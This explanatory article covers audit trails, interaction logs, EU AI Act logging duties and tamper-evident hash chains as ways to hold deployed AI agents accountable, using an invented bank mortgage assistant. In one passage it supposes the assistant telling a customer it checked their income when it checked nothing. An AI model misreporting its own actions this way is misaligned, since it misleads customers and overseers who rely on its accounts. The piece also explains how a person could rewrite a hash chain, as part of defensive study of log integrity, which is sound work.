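# Audit trails and interaction logs as a basis for holding deployed AI systems accountable

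## What an audit trail is and what accountability asks of it

An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record that links what a technical system did to the people and decisions that authorised it, so that others can review both later. Banks and accountants relied on audit trails long before anyone applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). Audit trails now matter for AI systems in everyday use, especially those that run on large language models, which are programs that generate text and can also operate other software. When such a system causes harm, or someone claims it has, the evidence is usually a log, which is a time-ordered record of events that software writes as it runs. Most logs exist to help engineers keep a service working, and a log that does this well may still be of little use to a regulator or a court.

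*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) works through an invented but ordinary case. A retail bank gives its customers an assistant, BankGPT, that answers questions about mortgages, while human loan officers keep the authority to lend. The bank's machine-learning team picks a base model from an outside provider. After a model risk committee approves the model and the training data, the team fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on old customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. Engineers write prompt templates, the standing instructions that surround each customer's question. They also connect the assistant to the product catalogue to look up current rates and add guardrails to block inappropriate content. The bank first releases the assistant to some web and mobile customers using a feature flag, a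 switch that turns a function on for chosen users.

Months later, a customer complains. The customer had followed the assistant's guidance, but the bank's underwriters then found the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. Compliance staff want to know which version of the model was answering at the time, which prompt template and settings it used, who approved that release, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix afterwards. In many organisations nobody can say, because staff never recorded some of these facts and the rest are scattered across experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and email threads.

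### The path of a request

BankGPT is a simple example of an agent, an AI system that acts through tools as well as producing text. The software that runs an agent is called its harness. The harness sends the customer's question to the model, which may reply with a tool call. A tool call is a request for software to act, such as by searching the catalogue for fixed-rate loans, and it includes arguments that specify the action. The harness carries out the call, returns the result to the model and passes the final answer to the customer. The table shows these steps for one question and adds an outside service, such as a credit-scoring company, that a fuller version of the assistant might consult.

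| Point on the path | What happens there | Who can write a record |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Types the question, reads the answer | The customer, by saving the chat or a screenshot |
| Application | Identifies the customer, applies the feature flag, forwards the question | The deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work (the bank) |
| Harness | Adds the prompt template, calls the model, carries out tool calls | Whoever runs the harness: the bank or a vendor |
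| Model | Receives the whole prompt, returns text or a tool call | The company that hosts the model, often its provider |
| Tool | Searches the catalogue with the arguments it receives | The team that runs the catalogue |
| Outside service | Returns a credit score | The company that runs the service |

Six parties could therefore each hold part of the record, but in practice reviewers of an agent mostly depend on one of them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. They also show how the record can omit events. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, handles only one tool call at a time. If a model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the whole answer and tells the model to send just one, but it records neither the rejected answer nor the rejection. The saved file contains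 nothing false and looks complete. Rejections for this reason or one other left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model.

Dai and colleagues could see the gaps because they kept a second record outside the harness. Any harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so another party can record events at those two points. The model's host may also keep its own copy of the calls. For the same experiments, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched their own record byte for byte. In the bank's case, a request to the model's provider before it deletes its data could therefore yield an independent record, meaning one written by a party that neither the audited system nor its operators control.

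Where a recorder sits also limits what it can record. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, describes three ways to attach a recorder to a coding agent. It can subscribe to events that the harness emits, read the transcript that the harness keeps, or sit as a proxy on the route to the model and the tools. A proxy works even with a harness that emits nothing, but it misses whatever takes another route. The proposal's format for a session log requires a session identifier, the harness's name and version, and a timeline in which each event has an identifier, a kind and a time. The model's name is optional, and so is the distinction between the model that the harness requested and the one that ran. These can differ when a general product name points to a series of dated versions. The bank could therefore have a log that meets the format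 and still be unable to say which model gave the advice.

### The same event in different records

The application's log may record BankGPT's recommendation of the unsuitable mortgage as a single line with a time, a page address and a success code. The interaction log, or transcript, holds the customer's question and the assistant's reply. A trace joins all the steps of that request under a shared identifier, so that an engineer can follow the prompt, the catalogue search, the rates returned and the answer. A reader could have all three records and still not know who made any of the decisions. An audit trail records which model version went live, on what date and with which prompt template, as well as which manager approved it, for which customers and on what conditions.

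Monitoring tracks the same event while the service runs, mostly in aggregate. The recommendation adds one to a count of mortgage answers, or triggers an alert if a guardrail fires. Staff may keep the count for years but delete the answer within weeks.

A model card sets out a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. The developer finishes it before the event, so it contains nothing about what happened. Ojewale and colleagues describe such documents as snapshots. A card that was accurate on the day of release can be useless for a complaint that arises months later, after several changes of prompt. The tools engineers use to track training runs record fine technical detail but often omit who approved a change and why.

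*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) sorts records another way, into those *from* a system, which show how it functioned, and those *about* a system, which show how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. The bank has some of each but nothing that links them. The same researchers surveyed 100 practitioners in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87% reported that their organisations automatically record information about the system. The most common purpose, at 74%, was to monitor or improve performance, so an investigator usually has to work with records designed for something else.

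### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a scholar of public administration, traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. The term now covers almost anything good about an institution, so Bovens proposes a narrower definition to make it usable again. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, a specific person or body such as a superior, a court or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

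Scholars dispute the last condition, and some hold that reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, since without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as public embarrassment, and another body may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still be very effective in obtaining redress.

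Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but his scheme applies to the bank with little change. The actor is the bank, the provider or a named manager. BankGPT does not qualify, because it owes nobody an explanation and bears no consequences. The forums might include the bank's own risk committee, a financial regulator, an ombudsman and a court, and each will want different information, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes handling this with separate views of one action record. Auditors would see policy versions, model and harness versions, the scope of the agent's credentials and any overrides. Someone affected by the action would see only that action, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy.

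The reverse difficulty is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. A forum can avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation or its most senior official to account. Bovens considers it morally far more adequate to judge each person by their actual contribution. This approach also requires the most evidence, and it is where an audit trail is most useful. Without one, the bank's review may blame whoever was most closely connected to the complaint.

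*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from auditability. In its example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email for a human operator. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. *Auditing* means reconstructing what the agent did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A system has *auditability* if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible, and makes that evidence available to the auditor.

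Nian and colleagues also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. The claim is too strong under Bovens's definition. A court could hold the bank liable for bad advice without an audit trail, because it can judge the organisation on the outcome. But the court would lack a proper explanation, and the bank might be unable to defend itself.

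Auditability also does not guarantee accountability. Suppose BankGPT's trail were complete and accurate, but the customer had no right to see it, the regulator had no power to demand it, and the compliance team that could read it reported to the executive who ordered the launch. Anyone with access could learn what happened, but nobody would have to justify it. Publishing the whole trail would not be enough either. Bovens considers transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) likewise values transparency only so far as it serves accountability, which requires relationships in which someone has to answer to the people the system affects.

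The survey by Chappidi and colleagues suggests that keeping records is much more common than facing questions about them. 87% of respondents said their organisations record automatically, while 11% had received outside queries or challenges about their records. The respondents came from an online panel and described many kinds of algorithmic system, so the figures are a rough guide.

People who expect questions may also change what they write. In the same survey, 23 of the 100 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. A forum with real power gives people reason both to keep good records and to doctor them, so records need stronger protection as the forum's power grows.

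### Recording decisions as events

Efforts to link technical records to human decisions predate today's agents. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that traceability requires records of how people created a system and for what purpose, as well as how it worked, and that it connects both kinds of record to the goals of governance. In the same year, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh helped to develop the related idea of reviewability, which treats an automated decision as a process that begins before the decision and continues after it. The technical and organisational parts of this process each need suitable records. Chappidi and colleagues adopt reviewability's requirement that these records be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible.

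Ojewale and colleagues turn these principles into a three-layer format for language models. In the *capture* layer, small pieces of software attached to the tools engineers already use emit an event whenever something notable happens, such as when a training run ends, a new version goes live, someone edits a prompt template or a guardrail fires. The *store* layer keeps the events in one sequence that software can add to but should never rewrite. The *use* layer lets an auditor check the sequence for alterations, filter it by model or deployment, compare two releases and export part of the sequence for an investigation.

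Each event has the same core fields: an event identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a field for details. Each event also has a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on the previous entry, which makes later changes to any entry detectable. The hash protects the record's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed it since it was written. As the SWE-agent case shows, integrity does not guarantee completeness, meaning that the record includes every relevant event.

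Unlike ordinary engineering logs, the design records human decisions in the same sequence as technical events. An *approval* might authorise a dataset, a release or an expansion to more customers. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope. An *attestation* is a statement that something is true, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each entry records the person who owns the decision, a rationale or statement, the models or deployments it covers, any constraints, and references to supporting documents. Because approvals and releases share identifiers, software can enforce rules across them, such as that no high-risk deployment may go live without a prior approval that covers it.

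The scheme works only if those identifiers are reliable. A model can stay the same while its instructions, tools or settings change, so a name such as "version 12" is reliable only if it covers all of them and nobody can move it to something else. A fingerprint that software computes from the contents is safer because it changes whenever they do. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) surveyed the public documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and AI systems. None recorded such a fingerprint by default for the model version, instructions, tools and configuration together. Among the 27 platforms for serving models or running agents, 16 offered fixed version numbers, but behind pointers that someone can redirect to another version. The survey covers only what vendors document, and default settings can change quickly. For now, a bank that relies on those defaults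 may be able to prove that a manager approved version 12, but not which model, instructions, tools and settings it included.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the design is feasible. They have not tested it in a working bank, and they call for studies of how auditors and regulators would use such a trail in practice. If BankGPT's engineers had installed one from the start, the review would look roughly like this.

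| Question for the review | Where staff would look in the trail | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Which model version was live? | Deployment events for that date and channel | Proof that the version label matches what ran |
| Which prompt template and settings were in force? | Configuration changes before that date | The reasons for choosing them |
| Was this customer in the approved group? | Rollout changes, and the scope stated in the approval | The application's record of this customer's access |
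| Who approved the release, and on what conditions? | Approvals and risk waivers | Evidence of how carefully the approver looked |
| What did the assistant tell the customer? | A hash of the reply | The words themselves, from an interaction log |
| Why did it recommend that mortgage? | Only the surrounding circumstances | Analysis of logs, and interviews with staff |

The fifth row results from a deliberate choice by Ojewale and colleagues, who favour metadata over raw text to protect privacy. Their library stores hashes of each request and reply, with at most a short preview. A reviewer who has the conversation from another source can use the hashes to check that it matches, but nobody can recover a deleted conversation from them. The bank therefore needs the interaction log as well as the audit trail, and a way to use an audit trail entry to find the matching conversation in the log.

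The trail would not show why the assistant gave this advice to this customer. Ojewale and colleagues state that a trail establishes the order of events but does not show that one caused another. Interviews also matter for understanding the human decisions. Azarang notes that software can check whether an approval came from an entitled person, covered the right release and followed the evidence it rests on, but cannot check the quality of the review. The trail would contain the manager's name, the time and a stated rationale, but the bank would have to ask whether the manager had opened the evaluation report before signing.

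## What laws and standards require to be recorded

A bank in the European Union (EU) would have a specific duty to keep logs from an assistant like BankGPT only if the assistant counted as high-risk under the EU's AI Act of 2024. An AI system can qualify through a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing or assessing a person's creditworthiness, or as a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device. An assistant that only explains mortgages, while loan officers decide who gets one, is probably not high-risk, but a version that graded customers' creditworthiness probably would be. The complaint about the unsuitable mortgage may therefore arise at a bank that had no duty under the Act to keep logs.

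### The European Union's logging duty

For high-risk systems the central provision is Article 12. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires them to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
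- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use.

Beyond this, the provider judges which events are worth recording. A routine edit to a prompt template, for example, is probably not a substantial modification, but such edits were among the first things BankGPT's reviewers wanted to know about.

The Article becomes specific for one use, remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a street camera with a watchlist. The log of such a system must at least be able to show:

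- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system checked its input against
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result.

An investigator who doubts an arrest could use these fields to find out when the system was running, which watchlist it searched, which image produced the match and who confirmed it. The list omits searches that found no match, so an investigator could not use them to count how often the system missed a person on the watchlist. It also omits the version of the matching software.

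Providers and deployers have a separate duty to keep the logs. The duty for providers is in Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The duty for deployers is in paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, in nearly identical terms. Each must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, to the extent that it controls them, for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period. Banks and other financial institutions that already have governance duties under EU financial law must keep the logs with the documents they must keep under that law, so its retention periods matter too.

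The condition about control is a problem for agents because other companies may hold their logs. A bank that rents its harness from a vendor may control very little of the log, and the company that hosts the model may hold the only independent copy of the calls. If that company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, these two articles do not apply to it. Article 25 of the Act gives the provider some leverage by requiring a written agreement with suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use that agreement to obtain the host's records.

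Six months is also short compared with the disputes that the logs might help resolve. A borrower may take a year or more to discover that a mortgage was unsuitable. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as those inside very large online platforms, and it has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. It can order a company to retain data, but the order cannot recover logs that the company has already lawfully deleted.

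### When the duties begin

None of these logging and retention duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, shortly before the first duties were due to start on 2 August. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

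They also clarified an exemption that may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years without meeting the logging requirements. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

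It is unclear how this exemption will apply to systems built on language models, which change every few weeks. A new base model would presumably count as a significant change in design, but a reworded prompt template might not. A company that relies on the exemption may have to show what it changed and when, which would require the kind of record the exemption excuses it from keeping.

For some products, the duty to keep logs may come from product law instead of the Act. The amending Regulation removed machinery from the group of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. It requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements, including one on keeping logs, to machinery law by 2 August 2028. For the other products in that group, the Commission may limit specific duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

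### Reporting serious incidents

Unlike logs, which accumulate whether or not anything goes wrong, incident reports start from a known harm. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for these reports. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

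The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If BankGPT gave a bad answer, its team would naturally fix the prompt that same afternoon, but this rule would forbid a fix made as part of the investigation if it obscured the cause. Article 73 has no equivalent rule for logs. Deleting them during an investigation would surely breach the provider's duty to cooperate, but nothing in the Article extends the six-month retention period before anyone recognises an incident.

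It is uncertain whether the reporting duty already applies. The amending Regulation sets no new date for the chapter containing Article 73, so on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The Regulation does not resolve this conflict, and an authority would probably struggle to penalise anyone before December 2027. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on the duty by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement presented a draft that September. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the amendments of July 2026.

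### The standards that are to fill in the detail

Two technical standards in preparation are supposed to tell providers how to meet Article 12 in practice: ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and prEN 18229-1, from their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical specification, and that the European one refers to it, places it within the AI Act and adds an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. The annex matters because a provider that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies.

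The public scope of ISO/IEC 24970 is brief. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an entry in an index of standards, the document describes common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events in AI systems, and organisations should use it with a risk management system. The German engineering association VDE gives more detail. Its summary of the drafts, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), lists these topics for the European standard:

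- how to implement logging
- how to use risk management to identify the right events
- logging for monitoring by the provider and by the deployer
- what the instructions for use must contain
- special provisions for remote biometric identification.

The table of contents of the international draft, which the German standards body DIN published with *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), lists what would trigger a log entry. In ordinary operation, the triggers include software errors, outlying inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and the results of those requests. Automated monitoring would trigger entries for unwanted bias, inputs from outside the system's domain and model drift, and human oversight would also trigger entries. A separate clause covers anomalies in the logging component itself, the kind of fault that left the gaps in SWE-agent's files.

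The draft's section on what a log must contain is about a page long and, according to VDE, concentrates on errors. It covers error codes, messages, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. BankGPT's unsuitable recommendation would have produced no error code, because the software worked. An entry triggered by the customer's request could still capture the recommendation if it included the answer. VDE also reports that the standard imposes no fixed schema and that its information model is only a sample to adapt, so two providers could both follow the standard and produce logs with different fields.

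Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft, and prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on the text. In early December, public listings disagreed about the status of ISO/IEC 24970. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, listed it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, the form used for a published standard, but beside a European label for a final draft. StandICT.eu still listed it as a final draft. The standard may have been published or be close to publication, but neither page confirms this.

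The actual requirements are not free to read. DIN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 from 76.70 euros, and the free preview of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) ends after the cover pages. prEN 18229-1 is not freely available either. A customer who wants to know what a bank's log should have contained must therefore buy the standard or trust someone else's summary.

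### Rules written for agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols, is working on rules for how agents prove who they are and obtain permission to act. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examines the first working-group version of its draft on agent identity management, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The draft sets seven minimum fields for an audit record:

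- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the person or system for which it acts, if there is one
- the resource or tool that it wants to use
- the action it requested and whether the authorisation system allowed it
- a time and an identifier that ties the record to the wider transaction
- any security attestation or risk state that influenced the decision
- any later remediation or revocation, with its cause.

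These fields are far closer to what a reviewer of BankGPT would need than the general terms of Article 12. They identify who acted, for whom and with what permission, and the draft requires the records to be tamper-evident. But as Zhao points out, the draft requires logs to record the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log could show that an agent asked to send an email and had permission to do so, but omit the recipient. Zhao also notes that the draft leaves each organisation to define its own policies and compliance criteria. The draft is still a work in progress, and its requirements bind only those who choose to implement it.

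The 2026 Singapore Consensus imposes no duties on anyone and is presented as scientific agreement on research priorities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew it up after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing the risks of agents lists auditability third among its ten principles. The principle appears under design and development, next to least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) and traceable identity, which makes auditability something developers build in before they test or release an agent. For record-keeping, the Consensus is mainly useful as evidence that people from competing companies and governments now regard auditability as basic practice.

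### American states require reports and frameworks

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires operating logs of AI systems in use. Both laws concern developers of the most advanced models. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), California's law has been in force since January 2026 and requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 does require a developer that redacts part of a published framework to keep the unredacted text for five years.

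A 72-hour reporting deadline gives developers some indirect incentive to keep good logs, since without them they will have trouble describing what happened. But developers choose which logs to keep. Neither law covers a bank that uses someone else's model, even though the bank may hold the only record of what its customers were told.

### What a precise duty looks like

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets much more exact recordkeeping duties for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Its Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must make, and Rule 17a-4 specifies how long and in what form the firm must keep them.

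Suppose a customer phones to buy 200 shares. The firm must make a memorandum of the order that shows:

- its terms, and any change or cancellation
- the account
- the time at which the firm received the order and the time at which it entered it
- the price at which the order was executed and, where feasible, the time
- the person responsible for the account, and anyone else who entered or accepted the order.

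The duty covers orders whether or not the firm executes them. SWE-agent discarded the records of rejected tool calls, and a broker that did the same with every order it could not fill would break the rule.

The firm must keep the memorandum for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. It must keep its business communications, and any approvals of them, for the same period, and its main ledgers for six years. Firms long had to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023 they may instead keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail that shows every change and deletion and who made it, and that lets someone re-create the original record.

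| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems in general | US broker-dealer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Events to record | Those relevant to three purposes | Named events, such as every order |
| Contents of an entry | Unspecified, except for remote biometric identification | A fixed list for each type of record |
| Actions that did not go through | Not mentioned | Orders count even if never executed |
| Minimum retention | Six months | Three or six years for most records |
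| Protection against changes | No specific rule for logs | Unerasable storage, or a trail of every change |
| Access for the regulator | On a reasoned request | Prompt production of complete, legible copies |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Act, which has to cover exam-marking software, border checks and medical devices in a single article. Share orders all contain much the same fields, while conversations about mortgages vary far more. Tool calls are more like share orders. Each has a tool, arguments, a time, a requester and a result, and the software can reject it or carry it out. Lawmakers who wanted a precise recording duty for agents could start with tool calls and leave free text to more general rules.

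### Compliance without knowledge

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, argues that an audit can reassure people without showing whether a service is any good. This objection applies to every duty described so far. Power studied the spread of auditing in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, when hospitals, universities and local authorities came under new forms of inspection. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they examined the organisation's systems for controlling it, and organisations responded by building systems that auditors could examine. In some places the resulting paperwork hardly affected the real work, while in others it took over because staff put their effort into whatever the audit measured.

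This objection applies easily to Article 12's general duty. The provider identifies the relevant events through its own risk management, so an assessor can check that the provider has a procedure for choosing events, that it followed the procedure, and that the system logs the chosen events. A log could pass all these checks and still be useless to the customer with the wrong mortgage. Something similar already happens with the Act's duty to assign competent people to oversee a system. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. According to the article, they need to name a reviewer, specify that person's authority and the trigger for stepping in, and keep a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

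Fixed fields are the best reply to Power, because they tie the record to the event and leave the firm less room to decide what the record is about. The broker's memorandum holds the time at which the firm received an order and, where feasible, the time at which it executed it. Years later, an examiner who suspects that the firm bought shares for itself before filling its customers' orders can compare those times with the firm's own trades, even if nobody who filled in the memorandum had that question in mind. Similarly, a court can find out who verified a biometric match because the log includes the person's name, whatever the police force thought the log was for. A given set of fields may still not be enough to settle a particular claim.

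Precise rules do not fully answer the objection. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's broker-dealer $125 million because staff, including managers, had for years discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had kept none of those messages. Meanwhile, its official archive kept growing. This is very close to what Power described, a record system in good order while some of the real work goes on elsewhere. The rule still helped, because it required the firm to keep business communications, so the SEC could prove a breach without knowing what the messages said. But the rule did not make the missing messages recoverable, and the SEC found that their absence had hampered some of its investigations.

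*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems share a decision. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was in charge or to oversight that nobody exercised. The paper proposes fields for changes of authority, the system's stated and observed roles, oversight checkpoints, attempts to repair misunderstandings, the grounds for an answer, and who owned the final decision.

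Article 12 names none of these fields, so the paper's reading of it is ambitious. The paper's diagnosis fits BankGPT well, because a reviewer would want to know whether the loan officer had taken over from the assistant before the customer acted on its advice. But people could fill in several of the fields by rote. For example, a manager can tick "oversight exercised" on every case in the queue. A field that software fills in from the event itself, such as the seconds between the assistant's recommendation and the manager's approval, would be harder to fake.

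## Whether a record is unaltered, complete and true

Even a field that software fills in from the event itself can be unreliable as evidence. Someone may edit it later, or the software may leave it blank or record the wrong value. A safeguard against one of these failures may not protect against the others.

BankGPT's log of the mortgage recommendation could fail in each of these ways. Suppose that after the complaint arrives, an employee with access to the database changes the logged recommendation from an interest-only mortgage to a repayment mortgage. The log then lacks integrity. Now suppose nobody alters the log, but the harness saved the assistant's second reply and not its first, which a guardrail had blocked. Every line is accurate, but the log is incomplete. Finally, suppose the catalogue returned a rate of 5.1% and a bug in the harness wrote 4.1%. The log is unaltered and has an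 entry for every event, but the rate it records is false.

A record can also accurately reproduce a false statement. If BankGPT tells a customer that it has checked their income, a log containing that sentence is a true record of the conversation even if the assistant checked nothing.

### How a hash chain works

The hashes in an audit trail come from a hash function, H, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two inputs that share a hash. A hash chain uses these properties to tie each entry in a log to everything before it. The software computes the hash of entry i from the entry's content, e(i), and the hash of the previous entry:

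h(i) = H(e(i), h(i−1))

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value, such as a row of zeros. The table shows a chain of four entries. Its four-digit hashes are invented for readability, since a real SHA-256 hash has 64 digits.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks which mortgage would suit an income of €30,000 | 0000 | a3f1 |
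| 2 | Assistant recommends an interest-only mortgage | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Customer asks how to apply | 7c20 | e85b |
| 4 | Assistant sends the application form | e85b | 19d4 |

Suppose the employee changes "interest-only" to "repayment" in entry 2 and changes nothing else. An auditor who recomputes the hash from the new content and a3f1 gets a different value, say 5b9e. The log has 7c20, so the auditor knows someone has changed the entry. The employee could also replace 7c20 with 5b9e, but the software used 7c20 to compute the hash of entry 3. Recomputing that hash with 5b9e no longer gives e85b, so the mismatch moves to entry 3. Removing entry 2, or swapping it with entry 3, also causes a mismatch.

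A more careful employee could get around this with a short script that changes entry 2 and recalculates the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4, since anyone can compute H. The new chain might end in c607 and would be as consistent as the old one, so an auditor with only the file would find nothing wrong. But if the auditor had noted the original final hash, 19d4, on the day of the conversation, they would see that the file now ends in a different one.

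Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the employee deletes entries 3 and 4, the hashes of the first two are still correct, and the log appears to show a customer who never asked how to apply. To detect the deletion, the auditor again needs the earlier copy of 19d4. That hash depends on all four entries, so a copy of it is enough to reveal a change to any of them, and the bank can give it to an outsider without sharing any of the conversation.

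### Keys and signatures

In 1999 the main worry was an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and protects everything the machine logged before the break-in. The intruder cannot read those entries, and cannot change or destroy them without being detected. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey outlined how the method works. The machine uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then puts the key through a one-way function to produce the next key.

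If the machine erases each old key, an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. The function that derives each key from the previous one cannot be reversed, so the intruder cannot produce valid codes for altered versions of the first 500 entries. A trusted person who kept the first key can derive all the others and check the whole log.

Kelsey added the caveat that the machine must be trustworthy when it writes the log. This is a serious limitation in a dispute over an AI system. The bank controls BankGPT's machines from the first entry, and if it also holds the first key, it can rewrite the log and compute a valid code for every entry.

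To make a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs a piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot produce one. If BankGPT's customer holds the bank's signature on 19d4, and the bank later produces a log of the same length that ends in c607, the customer can prove that the bank has kept two versions of the log.

Signatures are also useful for approvals. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a signed record for when an agent has halted and a person must decide whether it may resume. The software assembles the evidence, including the cause of the halt and a hash of the agent's trace. A named person adds a decision, its scope and a reason, then signs the evidence and the decision together. The software cannot forge the approval, and nobody can later attach it to different evidence. But a malicious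 decision still passes verification, and so does one signed with a stolen key. Requiring several people to sign makes a single stolen key less dangerous.

### Short proofs for long logs

To check one entry in a hash chain against a trusted copy of the latest hash, an auditor must process everything after that entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that this might take 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their prototype, which uses a Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes. To build the tree, the software hashes every entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains.

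The four mortgage entries have hashes a, b, c and d. The software computes H(a, b) and H(c, d), then hashes the two results together to get the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the bank gives the auditor the entry along with a and H(c, d). The auditor hashes the entry to get b, hashes a and b together, hashes that result with H(c, d), and checks that the outcome matches the root. The auditor never sees the other three entries. In a larger log, the unseen entries might be other customers' conversations.

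Doubling the log's size adds only one hash to each proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) builds a log of this kind for agents that run on personal computers. With 10,000 entries, each proof consists of fourteen 32-byte hashes, or 448 bytes.

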